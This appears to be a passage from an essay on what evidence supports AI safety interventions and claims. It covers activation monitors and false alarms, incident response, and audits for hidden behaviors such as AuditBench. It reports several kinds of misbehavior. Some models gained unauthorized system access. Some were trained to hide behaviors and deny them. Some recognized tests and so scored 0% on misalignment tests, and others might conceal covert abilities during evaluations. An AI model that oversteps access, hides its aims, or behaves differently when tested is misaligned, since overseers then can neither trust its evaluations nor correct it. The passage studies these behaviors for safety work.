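A monitor reads the model's activations without changing them, so it needs an account of the model's internals, but a weaker one than a repair needs. The direction it reads only has to track the behavior, even if ablating that direction would have no effect. Successful ablation doesn't show that a direction can be used to detect the behavior reliably.

The relevant evidence is how often the monitor misses harmful conversations and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The developer would need a second, more expensive check on everything flagged.

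Developers are building such monitors. Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example. A more interpretable detector isn't necessarily better. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

A monitor can also track the wrong direction. In one Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, so a monitor built on one would probably miss misalignment from the other. The developer can use the data account to choose what to test. If the training data came from several suppliers, for example, the test traffic should include prompts that resemble each supplier's material. The developer should repeat these tests after each fine-tuning run, because the direction may have changed.

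Some failures have nothing to do with either account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people had access to, from May 2025 to April 2026. Even perfectly accurate classifiers would not have helped, because they were not running.

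### Preventing a repeat after an incident

After an incident, the developer has to protect people who use the current model and keep the next model from doing the same thing. Restoring an older version may protect current users even if nobody has explained the behavior. If that isn't possible, the developer can use the mechanistic account to find a stopgap. The next model will go through training again, so preventing the behavior there usually requires changing the data.

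The developer first has to know how common the behavior is. In a review of incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, Anthropic says it first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth case when it examined them in August 2026. A behavior measure built from the first three cases would have left out anything distinctive about the fourth.

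It also helps to know which stage of training to change. In another experiment, Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained versions of two Gemini models. Their results on a range of safety tests, including tests for cheating on programming tasks, were remarkably similar to those of the finished models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. For Gemini, then, most of the opportunity to fix such behavior is in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

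Sometimes an investigation leads to particular data. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that in 2025 Anthropic found certain datasets were making Claude hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned AI. Acting on the data account makes sense in this case because the developer can change those datasets and see whether the hallucinations stop.

If the data account is wrong, the developer might change irrelevant examples, see the behavior disappear because of a different random seed, and learn of the mistake only after the next release. Several training runs and a random control guard against this. The developer should also look for the mechanism in the retrained models. If the behavior disappears but the mechanism remains, one of the four outcomes described earlier, the developer should be especially cautious, because a prompt outside the test set might still trigger the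 behavior.

### Claiming that a hazard is absent

A claim that a hazard is absent involves no intervention, so the working rule mostly doesn't apply. The strength of the claim depends on whether the search would have found the hazard if it existed. This favors behavioral tests over either the attribution or the interpretability account, because behavioral tests examine what the model does.

Some direct evidence for this preference comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny having it. In a similar exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of gaming its reward. Human teams can't repeat a search once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator.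 The agent questions a model, uses any extra tool it has, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second language model generated many varied prompts for the tool. Without those prompts, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat.

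Tools that use the model's internals helped on some targets. For models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points when they had the stronger kind. In one case, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, up from 1, compared with 15 using either of two behavioral tools.

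These results may depend as much on the investigator as on the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had the relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. None of the tools gave it access to the training data, so the benchmark doesn't test data accounts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviors also helps find ones that arise naturally.

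The success rates show how little a failed search can prove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and an audit with a 58% success rate finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

For the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2%. A failed search at that rate lowers the chance only to 8%.

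The main objection to relying on behavior is that a model may act differently when it detects a test. Barez and colleagues argue that the usual behavioral safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to conceal other aims. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes a milder example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's existing tests of misalignment, largely because it had become better at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

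Defenders of behavioral testing can answer that the 8% is also a behavioral result. The internal account made the test more informative but didn't replace it. The figure needs some caution, because steering can create its own problems. When AuditBench steered models toward honesty, they often produced false confessions of misalignment. Even so, the original 0% was clearly not good evidence of safety. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took a similar view of the field in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that partial understanding of a model is useful if other techniques fill in the gaps.

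Developers' safety claims already combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training data, and whether the model can keep secrets or reason in ways observers can't follow. Evidence that it lacks these abilities could support a claim of low risk even if the model had bad intentions.

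The company's next report left a wider margin. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, its individual claims implied that the risk from misalignment was very low, but Anthropic rated the risk as low rather than very low because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz agrees with the wider margin but doubts some of the evidence. Anthropic's report relies on evaluations to show that the models are bad at acting covertly, but a model that was good at it might hide that ability in an evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Outside reviewers can help assess evidence that the public never sees. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk.

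### Applying the rule to an invented incident

Suppose a company fine-tunes a health assistant on 40,000 conversations, and users report that it sometimes tells them to stop taking prescribed medicine. The company writes 2,000 test questions and finds such advice in 6% of the replies.

The data team's influence scores point to 2,000 conversations from one supplier. The interpretability team finds a direction for distrust of doctors, and the training examples that activate it most strongly come from patient forums. The company runs the following tests, training eight models for each change to the data.

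| Test | Rate of harmful advice |
|---|---|
| Ablate the direction in the current model | 0.5% |
| Ablate random directions in the current model | 5.8% |
| Retrain without the supplier's conversations | 5.6% |
| Retrain with the supplier's replies rewritten | 1.0% |
| Retrain with the forum replies rewritten | 5.7% |
| Retrain with random replies rewritten | 5.9% |

If the company can't restore an older version, the rule favors ablating the direction in the current model, provided the model's other answers remain sound. For the next model, it favors rewriting the supplier's replies. The success of ablation does not justify rewriting the forum replies, which activated the direction but apparently did not teach the behavior. The rule does not yet support using the direction as a monitor, because nobody has measured how often it would raise false alarms.

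The rule can fail to give an answer if the example changes slightly. Rewriting the supplier's replies could also make the assistant refuse 9% of ordinary health questions, up from 3%, while retraining on the original data and ablating the direction could leave refusals unchanged but harmful advice at 2%. Both accounts would have correctly predicted the effects of their interventions. The choice would then depend on how much harm a refusal does compared with bad advice, which can't be determined from either account.

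Rewriting might instead lower the rate only to 4%, and the data team might blame the rest on websites in the pretraining data. The company can't afford to repeat pretraining. It could test the idea on a small model, but the experiments on random seeds showed that a small model may respond differently. The rule then requires a wider margin but doesn't specify how wide, or whether the company should release the model at all.

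In the hardest case, everything appears to work, and the next model gives no harmful advice on any of the 2,000 questions. With 95% confidence, the true rate on such questions is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If users ask 100,000 similar questions a month, that still allows up to 150 harmful answers. If the model also recognizes the test questions as a test, even that limit doesn't apply to real users. Both teams would have checked their predictions with the same flawed measure and would agree that the problem was solved, so no disagreement would prompt more testing. The company would need to test the model on questions from real conversations, whatever the two accounts predict.
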